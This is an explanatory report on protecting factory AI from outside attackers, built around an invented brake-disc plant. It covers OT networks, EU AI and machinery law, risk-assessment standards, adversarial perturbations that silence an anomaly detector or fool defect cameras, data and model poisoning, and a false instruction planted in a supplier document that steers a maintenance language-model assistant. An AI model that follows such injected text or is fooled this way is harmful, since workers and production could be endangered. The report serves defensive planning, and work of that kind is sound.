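# Securing industrial AI against attack by third parties

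## Industrial AI and the third parties who might attack it

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence that monitors, inspects, predicts, advises on or controls production in a factory or plant. Examples include a camera model that picks out cracked parts and a program that warns of a failing pump. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 position paper from the International Society of Automation (ISA), dates AI in automation to the 1960s, when engineers began to build expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Neural networks entered control systems in the 1980s. In the 1990s the field started to move from knowledge that people wrote down to patterns that software learned from data. Learned models raise the new security problems because people didn't write the rules these models follow and can't easily inspect them.

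A third party here is anyone who tries to alter, stop or exploit an industrial AI system without authority, including an outsider who works through a compromised supplier or a stolen login. Factories once got much of their protection from isolation, because their control computers used obscure protocols and had no outside connections. That protection is weakening. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a 2026 draft guide for manufacturers from the US standards institute NIST, warns that attackers increasingly target plant systems as companies connect them to office networks.

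### The computers behind the machines

Information technology (IT) handles data such as orders, email and payroll. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's 2023 guide to OT security describes the control loop that is central to OT. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve or motor works to reduce the difference. On a hydraulic press, the sensor might read 190 bar when the set point is 200. The controller opens a valve slightly to raise the pressure, and the next reading shows whether that was enough.

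The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that switches and regulates a machine according to fixed logic. An engineer can read that logic line by line and work out what the PLC will do with a given input, which nobody can do with a large neural network. A database called a historian also stores the plant's readings and events over time, which engineers use for analysis and which can serve as training data for AI. An AI model that has to respond quickly often runs on an edge device, a computer beside the machine, because sending data to a distant data centre and back would take too long.

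OT is hard to defend for reasons that have little to do with AI. Office computers last three to five years and usually get security updates promptly. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes on operating systems that no longer receive fixes, and updates may have to wait for a stoppage planned weeks ahead. Plants also put human safety first and the process second, whereas the main worry in an office is the data. NIST therefore rules out any security measure that impairs safety, such as a password prompt in front of an emergency stop.

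### The Purdue model, from field device to head office

Engineers commonly draw all this as a stack called the Purdue model, with the machinery at the bottom and the business at the top. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance marks where AI is or might be used in this stack, and the examples below come from it.

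| Level | What sits there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Mainly a source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar controllers | Small ready-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software for one line or cell | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
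| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians and the software that manages production across the site | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models are mostly used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This is somewhat reassuring because a mistake at level 5 may only waste office staff's time, but one at level 1 can move a valve before anyone notices.

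Real connections do not always follow the diagram, though. CISA warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need internet access to function. A controller that needs this access belongs at level 1 in the diagram but connects directly to the internet, bypassing every level in between.

### A factory that makes brake discs

Take an invented factory that makes 10,000 brake discs a day and has three AI systems.

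In System A, a camera photographs each disc, a model on an edge device beside the line checks the photo for cracks and other flaws, and a PLC pushes defective discs off the conveyor.

System B is an anomaly detector on a hydraulic press. It reads 40 sensors (pressure, oil temperature, motor current and so on) and raises an alarm when the pattern departs from normal. Its only output is the alarm, and people decide whether to stop the press.

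System C is a language-model assistant for the maintenance staff. It reads manuals, supplier documents and repair tickets, and drafts work orders for a person to approve. One proposed version can also change press settings.

The first two closely resemble systems in real plants. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that finds misaligned parts and surface cracks on a line making disposable lighters, and a model that learned from three years of sensor data from an industrial press and predicted failures up to a month ahead. Attacks on automated inspection are already a research topic at Philips, which makes shavers at its factory in Drachten in the Netherlands. *Machine Beats Machine* (2022), which pits attacking software against defending software, used 1,194 images of a shaver's decorative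 part, some of them doctored, to study how a defender could detect the doctored ones.

Systems A and B sit low in the Purdue model, close to the machines, and have narrow jobs. System C starts at level 4, where it works with documents. The proposed version would reach down to the press controller at level 1, so text from outside the company could influence hydraulic pressure. The nine agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.

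### Accuracy, robustness, security and safety

Accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right under normal conditions. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 discs are defective, and System A passes 3 of those and rejects 47 sound ones. It has made 50 mistakes, so it is 99.5% accurate. (A model that passed every disc would still score 99%, which is a good reason to count missed defects separately.)

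Robustness is how well that performance survives ordinary disturbances that nobody intends. *CorrGAN* (2022) gives steam, smoke and changing light as examples of disturbances that spoil a camera's view on a factory floor. If glare on the metal makes System A reject good discs on sunny afternoons, the system has a robustness problem.

Security concerns deliberate disturbance. An outsider who logs in to the edge device and makes the model less sensitive, so that it passes cracked discs, has broken System A's security, even though the original model was as accurate and robust as ever. Security specialists divide the field into integrity, availability and confidentiality. For the factory, these concern whether an outsider can alter the system, stop it or steal information from it.

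Functional safety is about preventing injury and physical damage. A light curtain on the press stops the ram when a hand breaks the beam, whatever any AI model outputs at that moment. A press without one is dangerous even if nobody attacks it. Security still matters for functional safety, because an attacker may target the protection itself. The Triton malware, which Chigullapally and colleagues describe, attacked safety systems of this general kind.

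The word "robustness" can be confusing because it sometimes covers deliberate attacks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality standard for AI that lists adversarial data as a threat to robustness, along with unfamiliar and invalid data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish robustness, which concerns unintentional causes of failure, from cybersecurity, which concerns intentional ones. Their distinction suits a factory better because a model can pass every test for one and fail badly on the other.

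### Random noise and chosen noise

A much simplified version of System B shows how. It multiplies each of its 40 readings, which run from 0 to 100, by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and raises an alarm whenever the total is above 10. In this example, a seal begins to leak, the total rises to 12 and the alarm sounds.

Now suppose each of the 40 readings is off by 1 point, up or down at random. Each error raises or lowers the total by 0.1, and the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical net effect of 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63. Silencing the alarm takes a drop of 2, so at least 30 of the 40 errors must be downward. That happens in about one in 900 sets of readings, and if the errors are independent from one set to the next, the alarm will probably return with the next set.

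An attacker who can alter the readings and knows the weights can reliably reduce the total by lowering each reading that has a positive weight by 1 and raising each reading that has a negative weight by 1. No reading moves further than it did in the random case, but all forty changes now reduce the total. It falls by 4, to 8, and the alarm stays silent for as long as the attacker keeps altering the readings this way.

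*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If each of *n* inputs moves by ε and the weights have average magnitude *m*, changes chosen by an attacker add up to ε × *m* × *n*. Random changes partly cancel, and their total is typically about ε × *m* × √*n* if the weights are of similar size. The attacker's changes therefore have √*n* times the effect, which is about 6 times for 40 sensors and 512 times for a greyscale photograph of 512 by 512 pixels (262,144 inputs).

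Real models are not simple sums, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that much the same holds for them as long as the boundary between one answer and another does not curve too sharply. Random noise then has to be roughly √*d* times as large as the smallest deliberate change that flips the answer, where *d* is the number of inputs. They also showed that an attacker who can choose freely only within a random 1% of the possible directions needs a change only about ten times the minimum. For the 512-pixel photograph, that change is still about fifty times smaller than the random noise required to flip the answer.

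Training a model with random noise does little to protect it against maliciously altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a model that reads handwritten digits. Before the extra training, the model misread 89.4% of the maliciously altered digits. Training with two kinds of random noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on maliciously altered digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

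The same result is even stronger for industrial images. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) tests two defect detectors, trained with random noise, on photographs of bottles, grids, toothbrushes and wood. It measures AUC, where 100 means that the detector ranks every defective item above every sound one and 50 is no better than guessing. On clean photographs the detectors averaged 99.2 and 97.8. An attack that shifted pixels by at most 2 steps out of 255, in directions chosen to mislead the detectors, cut those averages to 0.45 and 2.7. Scores that far below 50 mean that the attack almost reversed the ranking. A detector designed to resist such changes still scored 96.9, so the weakness is not inevitable. The attack also requires detailed knowledge of the model and a way to alter its images, and an outsider does not automatically have either.

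The closest evidence for sensor data comes from water systems. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), adding just 1% noise, chosen by an attacker, to the sensors substantially reduced the accuracy of a detector at a water-treatment testbed, though separate rule-based checkers caught 88% of the attacks. Newer work on other image models also found chosen noise harmful. In *RefSR-Adv* (2026), photo-sharpening models largely withstood random noise but not chosen noise of the same size. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), which tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated pictures, random noise did some damage too.

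The cause of this effect is less settled than its existence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are far from linear even close to a given input, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random one. This undercuts the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave, so the weighted sum above is best taken as an illustration. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that mistakes under random noise and mistakes under attack are signs of the same underlying weakness. The toy System B makes this plausible, since one random pattern in 900 already silences its alarm and an attacker only has to pick such a pattern on purpose. A noise test is therefore worth running, but passing 899 times out of 900 is hardly any evidence that the system would withstand an attacker, even though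 it is a good sign that the system can tolerate worn sensors.

### Who the attackers are

System A's edge device can illustrate four terms: vulnerability, threat, attack and risk. Many networked industrial devices ship with a default password. If nobody at the factory changed this one, the password is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through the system, such as a criminal group scanning the internet for devices with default passwords. An attack is an actual attempt to do harm, such as logging in to change which discs the camera rejects. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the magnitude of the harm. The same password poses a much larger risk on a device that decides which brake discs reach cars than on one that counts pallets.

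Criminals mostly want money, and a stopped production line puts a manufacturer under pressure to pay. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, led to a shutdown that disrupted supplies along the East Coast. States have other aims and are more patient. The Stuxnet worm, generally attributed to governments, evaded detection while it tampered with the PLCs of uranium centrifuges until the machines broke. Activists may want to embarrass a company or halt work they object to. NIST's list of adversaries includes all of these, as well as terrorists, insiders and people who run networks of hijacked computers.

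The list does not include competitors as a separate group, but any factory should consider them. A rival could save years of work by stealing a press's settings, the photographs of its defects and the trained model that sorts good discs from bad, whereas it would gain little from stopping the press.

The list dates from 2023, and NIST has begun to revise the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). Stuxnet, Triton and the Colonial Pipeline attack all hit conventional computers, so they show that capable people will attack industrial targets, but not that they will attack the AI.

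Any of these attackers may get in through someone the factory trusts. A supplier makes the AI or the machine, an integrator installs and connects it, and the operator runs the factory. The press maker may keep a remote connection for diagnosis, and the integrator's technician may plug a laptop into the line twice a year. An attacker who breaks into either firm gains its access to the factory. System C also reads the suppliers' documents, so an outsider who can change a document may be able to steer the assistant without logging in to anything at the factory. Insiders matter here mainly because an outsider can steal or buy their logins.

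This report does not cover accidents and honest mistakes. NIST gives the example of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a set point, which training and good screen design can help prevent. Mistakes become relevant when an attacker exploits them. If maintenance staff habitually approve System C's work orders unread at the end of a shift, an attacker who knows this can time a false order to arrive then.

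## Which rules apply to the machine, the AI and the factory

The rules that cover attacks on factory AI are spread across several laws. The EU has the most detailed rules. Its product laws apply to the companies that supply machines, software and AI, and a separate cybersecurity law applies to the factory that runs them. A factory that builds a machine or substantially changes one can also take on a supplier's duties. The product laws also apply to foreign suppliers that sell into the EU.

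### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The rule closest to this subject is in the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text. Under paragraph 5, high-risk AI systems must be resilient when unauthorised third parties exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

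- data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from;
- model poisoning, which tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- evasion, which changes the inputs of a running model so that it gives a wrong output;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract a model, its training data or other secrets;
- flaws in the model itself.

The article contains no numbers, which is sensible in one way because the risks differ so much between systems. But a supplier can't tell from the text how much resilience is enough, so technical standards have to supply the detail. Nolte and colleagues also identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

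### When factory AI is high-risk

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI, and most factory AI that qualifies will do so through product law. The AI must be a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or must itself be such a product. In addition, that product must require a "third-party conformity assessment". (The third party here is an independent inspection body, not an attacker.)

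In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as quality control, performance optimisation or automation does not qualify. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its supplier intended.

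I would not make too much of the narrowing, since the failure test survived it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment by about two months, interpret the old definition in much the same way. In their example, AI that makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating does not count, because its failure would just leave the house cold or increase the bill.

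Purely financial loss doesn't count either, so much inspection and maintenance AI falls outside the definition. A model that detects scratched paint or predicts when a pump will need a new bearing saves money, and its errors usually don't injure anyone.

Some maintenance AI counts as a safety component. The Commission's draft examples of safety functions include detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to physical harm and detecting wear in parts whose failure could injure someone. The supplier's instructions, technical documents and sales material define the intended purpose, so their wording can affect the classification. System B, the anomaly detector on the press, is probably not a safety component if its supplier sells it as a way to reduce downtime and other devices protect the staff. The same model would probably qualify if the supplier sold it as protection against bursting hoses.

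System A, the camera that inspects brake discs, is harder to classify. The exclusion for quality control covers only non-safety aspects, and a cracked brake disc is a safety matter. But System A is a component of the inspection line, not of the disc or the car, and the draft guidelines refer to danger "in the product context". That probably means danger from the line itself, which would leave System A out. Because this is uncertain, the factory should write down its reasoning.

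The condition about independent assessment excludes many more systems, because EU machinery law lets the makers of most machines certify their own products. Its short list of exceptions includes machine-learning components that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving" behaviour, but it is debatable whether a model that stops learning before delivery fits that description. Even a high-risk system does not always need an outside inspector, since its maker can still follow official standards instead where a product law allows it.

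AI can also be high-risk because of how it is used, regardless of the product it belongs to. The areas concerned include critical infrastructure and employment, according to the law firm William Fry. Safety AI in a waterworks could qualify, but a brake-disc factory is not critical infrastructure in this sense. Employment is more likely to surprise a manufacturer. If System C, the maintenance assistant, began allocating repair jobs based on technicians' behaviour, it could become high-risk even if it controlled no machines. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

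### Why AI in machinery now follows machinery law

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products listed in Section A of its Annex I, such as lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they take effect only through each sector's own law. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15(5) of the Act will not directly bind the maker of a press with a high-risk AI safety component.

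The Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, suppliers can use those written for the AI Act. A supplier that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. Only standards that the EU has officially referenced give this presumption, so the AI cybersecurity standard, which is still a draft, does not yet do so.

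The European Parliament and Council justified the move by pointing to overlaps between the two laws. Otherwise, a press maker would have had to comply with both for one machine, which is a burden for a small firm. But the same regulation describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, and the Act already let suppliers cover AI risks in their existing risk and quality procedures, so the saving may be modest.

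There is a gap until 2028, but the move is not its main cause. The high-risk rules for products that stayed in Section A also start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, so a press maker would have waited just as long under the old arrangement. The move does make machinery depend on the Commission adopting the delegated acts on time. If they are late, presses will still have no AI rules when the rules for lifts start in August 2028.

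A less obvious gap, in the duties of companies that use the machines, could last longer. Besides the technical requirements, the delegated acts must cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires companies that use high-risk AI to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. A factory may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties for a high-risk press than a hospital has for a high-risk scanner.

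### Protection against corruption

The Machinery Regulation has its own security rule, which applies whether or not a machine contains AI. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains the rule for machine builders. Corruption here means accidental or deliberate interference with software, data or signals. Connecting another device to a machine, on site or remotely, must not lead to a dangerous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of lawful or unlawful interference with its software. The regulation covers machines that reach the market from 20 January 2027, so this rule will apply about eighteen months before the AI requirements.

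It covers only the protection of people from dangerous machines. It clearly applies if an outsider remotely disables the light curtain on a press, but probably not if an outsider makes System A pass cracked discs, because the line remains safe to stand beside. It also doesn't cover theft of a model.

The planned standard EN 50742 gives machine builders two ways to comply, called Approach A and Approach B in the draft that CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, sent out for comment (*Safety of machinery*, 2025). Approach A suits builders who have not worked with IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems. They examine how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker would be and how much time the attacker would have. They then give each safety function a security level from 0, for a completely isolated network, to 3, for a highly probable or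 almost certain attack. A press's light curtain might move up this scale when the maker adds a remote maintenance connection. Approach B lets builders who already use IEC 62443 rely on that work.

IBF Solutions reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft was out for its final vote. A presumption of conformity requires both approval of the draft and an official reference from the EU.

Older machines are the larger problem because the 2025 draft excludes machinery installed before the standard's publication. A press from 2022 that stays in service for 15 years will run until 2037 without the standard applying to it. The draft also does not address the role of the user.

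### What draft EN 18282 leaves out

EN 18282 is the standard intended to support Article 15(5). The current draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers the same five problems as the article and sets out measures, tests and documents to address them. Suppliers of AI that is not high-risk can use it voluntarily. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a supplier may choose another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

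The draft standard EN 18282 covers only weaknesses specific to AI. It does not cover the default password on System A's edge device, which is a conventional weakness, even though that may be an attacker's easiest way in. The AI Act is broader. Under its recital on cybersecurity, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, suppliers should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account as appropriate. A supplier that followed only EN 18282 could protect its model well and still leave the computer it runs on poorly protected.

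The draft dates from May 2026 and could still change. The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave 15 July 2026 as the deadline for comments. The remaining steps could be quick. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive consultation. Comments are then held over for the next version, so if EN 18282 takes this route, the first edition may come out with known criticisms unanswered.

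### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with that default password. It sets cybersecurity requirements for manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as edge devices, PLCs and installed software. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours.

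A high-risk AI system that meets this act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. For example, a declaration that covers only passwords and updates does not show that the system is protected against poisoning of its training data.

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, applies to the factory itself. It covers organisations in listed sectors, including makers of motor vehicles and their parts, generally if they have at least 50 staff or if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A plant that makes 10,000 brake discs a day would almost certainly be covered. It must take proportionate measures, approved by its management, to manage cyber risk across the systems it uses, including risks from suppliers. After a significant incident, it must send the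 authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

NIS2 covers systems A, B and C as part of the factory's computer systems, whatever their status under the AI Act, because it does not single out AI. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to turn the directive into national law. Several missed the deadline, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025, so a factory's operator needs to check the version in its own country.

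### Outside the EU

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 15(5) for factory AI. NIST's guide to OT security and the nine-agency principles on AI in OT are voluntary for private manufacturers, although a customer can make them binding by contract. Federal workplace-safety law is mandatory, but it covers dangerous machines, not attacks on AI. In Great Britain, the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026) shows that machinery regulations from 2008 were still in use in August 2026. The British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity is voluntary. China has stricter rules for networks in general. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a graded protection scheme, which has specific provisions for industrial control systems.

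### The rules applied to the brake-disc factory

The table assumes that the factory is in the EU and large enough for NIS2, which therefore applies in every row.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main duties of suppliers and integrators |
|---|---|---|
| A: disc inspection | Probably not, though the safety role of brake discs leaves some doubt | Cyber Resilience Act for the camera and edge device; Machinery Regulation for a new inspection line |
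| B: press anomaly detector | Probably not as a maintenance aid; possibly if people's safety depends on it | Cyber Resilience Act; AI requirements in machinery law by August 2028 if high-risk |
| C: assistant that drafts work orders | No, unless it starts to allocate work by judging staff | Cyber Resilience Act if the supplier sells it as installed software |
| C: version that changes press settings | Possibly, if a wrong setting could injure someone | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption, if the change counts as a substantial modification |

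The last row needs the most care. If connecting System C to the press creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection, whoever connects them, which could be the integrator or the factory, may legally become the manufacturer of the modified press. A hard limit, meaning a bound that a controller or hardware enforces and no AI output can exceed, would help both legally and technically. If the press cannot exceed a safe pressure whatever System C outputs, it is much harder to argue that a failure of System C endangers anyone.

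## Assessing security risk at design, development and deployment

Most of the rules above call for protection in proportion to the risk, so somebody has to work out what the risk is. There is "no simple recipe" for securing an industrial control system, writes ISA (2020) in its edition of IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the IEC 62443 family that covers risk assessment. Systems face different threats, and companies tolerate different amounts of risk. The order of work is much the same everywhere, though. For System A, the camera that inspects brake discs, it could go like this:

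1. Define the use and its limits. System A may reject discs, but it may not stop the line.
2. List the assets, such as the camera, the model, the training photographs and the connection to the PLC.
3. Find vulnerabilities. The edge device still has its default password.
4. Identify threats. A criminal group could log in and demand money to leave the line alone.
5. Estimate the risk from how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do.
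6. Choose measures. The factory changes the password and blocks logins from outside.
7. Test the measures by trying to log in as an attacker would.
8. Accept or refuse the residual risk, which is whatever remains once the measures are in place.
9. Document the findings, the decision and the reasons for it.

### Two standards, one assessment

Draft EN 18282, the planned European standard on AI cybersecurity, closely follows this order. Clause 5 sets up the overall framework, and clauses 6 to 12 go through the steps. IEC 62443-3-2 has seven main requirements, called zone and conduit requirements (ZCRs), and divides the fifth into 13 smaller ones.

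| Step | Draft EN 18282 | IEC 62443-3-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and its limits | Clause 6: relevant circumstances | ZCR 1: system under consideration |
| List assets | Clause 6, with AI-specific assets in Annex D | ZCR 1: inventory and drawings; ZCR 3: zones and conduits |
| Find vulnerabilities | Clause 7 | ZCR 5.2 |
| Identify threats | Clause 8 | ZCR 5.1 |
| Estimate risk | Clause 9 | ZCR 2: initial assessment; ZCR 5.3 to 5.5: detailed assessment |
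| Choose measures | Clause 10 | ZCR 5.6: target security level; ZCR 5.8 and 5.12: existing and additional measures |
| Test | Clause 11 | No separate step |
| Accept or refuse | Clause 9.3 | ZCR 5.11: comparison with tolerable risk; ZCR 7: operator's approval |
| Document | Clause 12 | ZCR 5.13 and ZCR 6 |

*Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a guide from an industry group, the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, explains how the IEC method works in practice. The team first draws a boundary around the system under consideration. It then makes an initial assessment, assuming that an attack succeeds and considering only how bad the result would be. If that result is tolerable, the team can skip the detailed assessment, but the alliance expects this to be rare.

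The team also divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. In the detailed assessment, the team estimates the risk for each zone and conduit as if there were no protection, sets a target security level, and then estimates the risk again with existing protection included. If the result is too high, the team adds measures until every residual risk is tolerable.

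Target security levels run from 1 to 4, a different scale from the 0 to 3 used in draft EN 50742. Higher levels add requirements. For logins to a control system, for example, level 1 requires the system to identify its human users, and level 2 requires it to identify each user individually. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for logins from untrusted networks, and level 4 requires this second proof for logins from any network.

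If the factory expects one successful attack on a zone every 10 years but will tolerate only one every 1,000 years, it needs a hundredfold reduction. In the alliance's example, each level makes a successful attack about ten times less likely, so the target would be level 2. The tenfold step is a convenient assumption, not a measured effect.

CEN-CENELEC wrote draft EN 18282 mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI on the market or into service, whereas IEC 62443-3-2 is also meant for the operator and requires the operator's approval. The IEC method is general, so the team must identify for itself weaknesses such as poisoned training data, which the European draft covers in detail. The two standards also take threats and vulnerabilities in opposite orders, but this makes little difference because a team has to match them up anyway.

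It therefore makes sense to use IEC 62443-3-2 as the frame and add the AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats, measures and tests from draft EN 18282. CEN-CENELEC does not intend that draft as a separate risk management system, and its companion draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers the overall process. For System A, the same people would rate the default password and the model's sensitivity to altered images in a single list. Final acceptance should wait for the test results, even though draft EN 18282 covers acceptance two clauses before testing.

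Everyone also has to use the same rating scale. The alliance's example tables contradict each other. In its risk matrix, a likelihood of 5 produces the highest risk, but in its likelihood scale, 5 means an attack is so unlikely that it can be ignored. A factory that used both tables could rank its worst risk last.

Belliardi (2026), in *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, argues that the whole approach is hard to apply to machine learning. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee behind the series but was giving a personal opinion. The classical method relies on fixed roles, quantifiable risk and incidents that engineers can reproduce, but AI agents can change roles, and a model may give different outputs for the same input. This is a good reason to distrust precise likelihoods for AI failures. It matters less for the initial assessment, which assumes the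 worst case and needs no likelihood.

### Where the system ends

An assessment can go wrong at its first step if the team examines the model but not its connections. In a demonstration on a laptop, System C, the maintenance assistant, reads documents and writes text, and the worst result is a bad answer. In the factory, it receives documents from suppliers and sends work orders to people who repair a press. The alliance recommends that the assessment cover everything from the sensors and actuators up to the interface with office IT, including any cloud service that does part of the plant's work.

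Connected devices make the boundary harder to draw. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) gives guidance on applying the 62443 series to the industrial internet of things, meaning industrial equipment with built-in connectivity. One such device can do jobs that used to be done in several zones, and a cloud service may do part of a job that one device used to do alone. IEC also observes that many products that send data from controllers straight to business systems seem to be designed without regard to the levels they cross.

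Under the IEC guidance, the team assesses functions as well as physical devices. System A's edge device might send reject signals to the PLC and also upload photographs to its supplier for retraining. These functions have different security needs, so the team should assess them separately and check whether an attacker who controls the upload could reach the reject signal. For the supplier's cloud service, the factory would list the properties it needs, such as availability and confidentiality, and verify that the service has them before trusting it. The guidance is provisional. IEC withdraws documents of this type after four years and is already revising much of the series.

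### Three points at which to decide

A factory's team should go through the sequence at design, at development or purchase, and again at deployment. The team can reuse its earlier work each time, but the decision is different at each stage, and so is how hard it is to change plans.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence required | Still cheap to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Plant manager, advised by process, safety, maintenance and security staff | Comparison with non-AI options; worst-case consequences; drawing of the proposed connections | Whether to use AI, what it may control and what it connects to |
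| Development or purchase | Plant manager or budget holder, with the security lead's agreement | Origin of data, models and software; supplier's test results; draft contract | Supplier, model, hosting and contract terms |
| Deployment | Plant manager, after the integrator has handed over its results | Comparison of the installed system with the assessed one; test results; list of residual risks | Logins, permissions, network rules and the starting date |

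### Design: should System C change press settings?

CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI. Their guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets measurable goals, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and conditions, such as few false alarms. The format is useful, but the only risk in the example is that the company might replace equipment too early. A factory that copies it should add the risk that the AI misses a failure, because a saboteur would want that to happen.

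The proposed version of System C could change press settings. The press needs a new pressure setting whenever the line switches to another type of disc, which happens six times a day. A technician takes 5 minutes to look up and enter each setting, or 30 minutes a day. System C could reduce that to almost nothing. But the factory could instead store a list of tested settings in the PLC, one for each type of disc, and the technician could select the right one in a minute. That would take 6 minutes a day, so System C would save only about 6 minutes a day more than the list.

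In the initial assessment, the other side of the comparison, the team ignores all safeguards and assumes that an attacker has taken control of System C, perhaps through a false instruction in a supplier's document. The attacker could then set a pressure that bursts a hose next to a worker. If the list is in the PLC, System C has no connection to the press, so the attacker could not directly change the pressure. The plant manager refuses the connection. At this stage that means deleting a line from a drawing, but after installation it could mean reprogramming the PLC and retraining the staff.

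A different factory might have a better reason to give AI some control, for example if the best pressure changed with the oil temperature throughout the day. CISA advises limiting active control without a person involved. The design could require a technician to approve each change, and a hard limit in the PLC could reject anything outside 180 to 210 bar. The stored list would be the fallback if the AI failed. The hard limit would not stop every attack, because it would accept a setting of 209 bar when the right one is 190, which might ruin a shift's production.

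System C is refused control of the press, but it still drafts work orders, and a false one could lead a technician to take a safety device out of service. The team therefore assesses the drafting function in detail too.

### Development or purchase: who does what, and what must the supplier disclose?

IEC divides the work by role. The operator is accountable for the security of the whole installation and decides how much residual risk is acceptable. The other parties need to know that level before they start. The supplier's work includes the product's security functions and continuing support, and the integrator's includes validating the protection of the installed system. A maintenance contractor, if there is one, also handles decommissioning, which typically includes erasing sensitive data.

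Even when these roles are defined, each party can assume that another has done the work. System A's supplier might expect the integrator to change the default password, while the integrator expects the device to arrive secured and the operator assumes that the two specialist firms have dealt with it. The contract should name one party for each task and specify what proof that party must deliver. For example, the integrator could provide a record showing that the default password no longer works.

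The contract is also the factory's best chance to get information. Drawing on CISA's advice, it should require the supplier to:

- describe every AI feature in the product and say where the models run;
- report vulnerabilities, and any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- state where plant data goes and whether the supplier may use it for training;
- say whether the product can work on site without a permanent internet connection;
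- let the operator switch AI features off.

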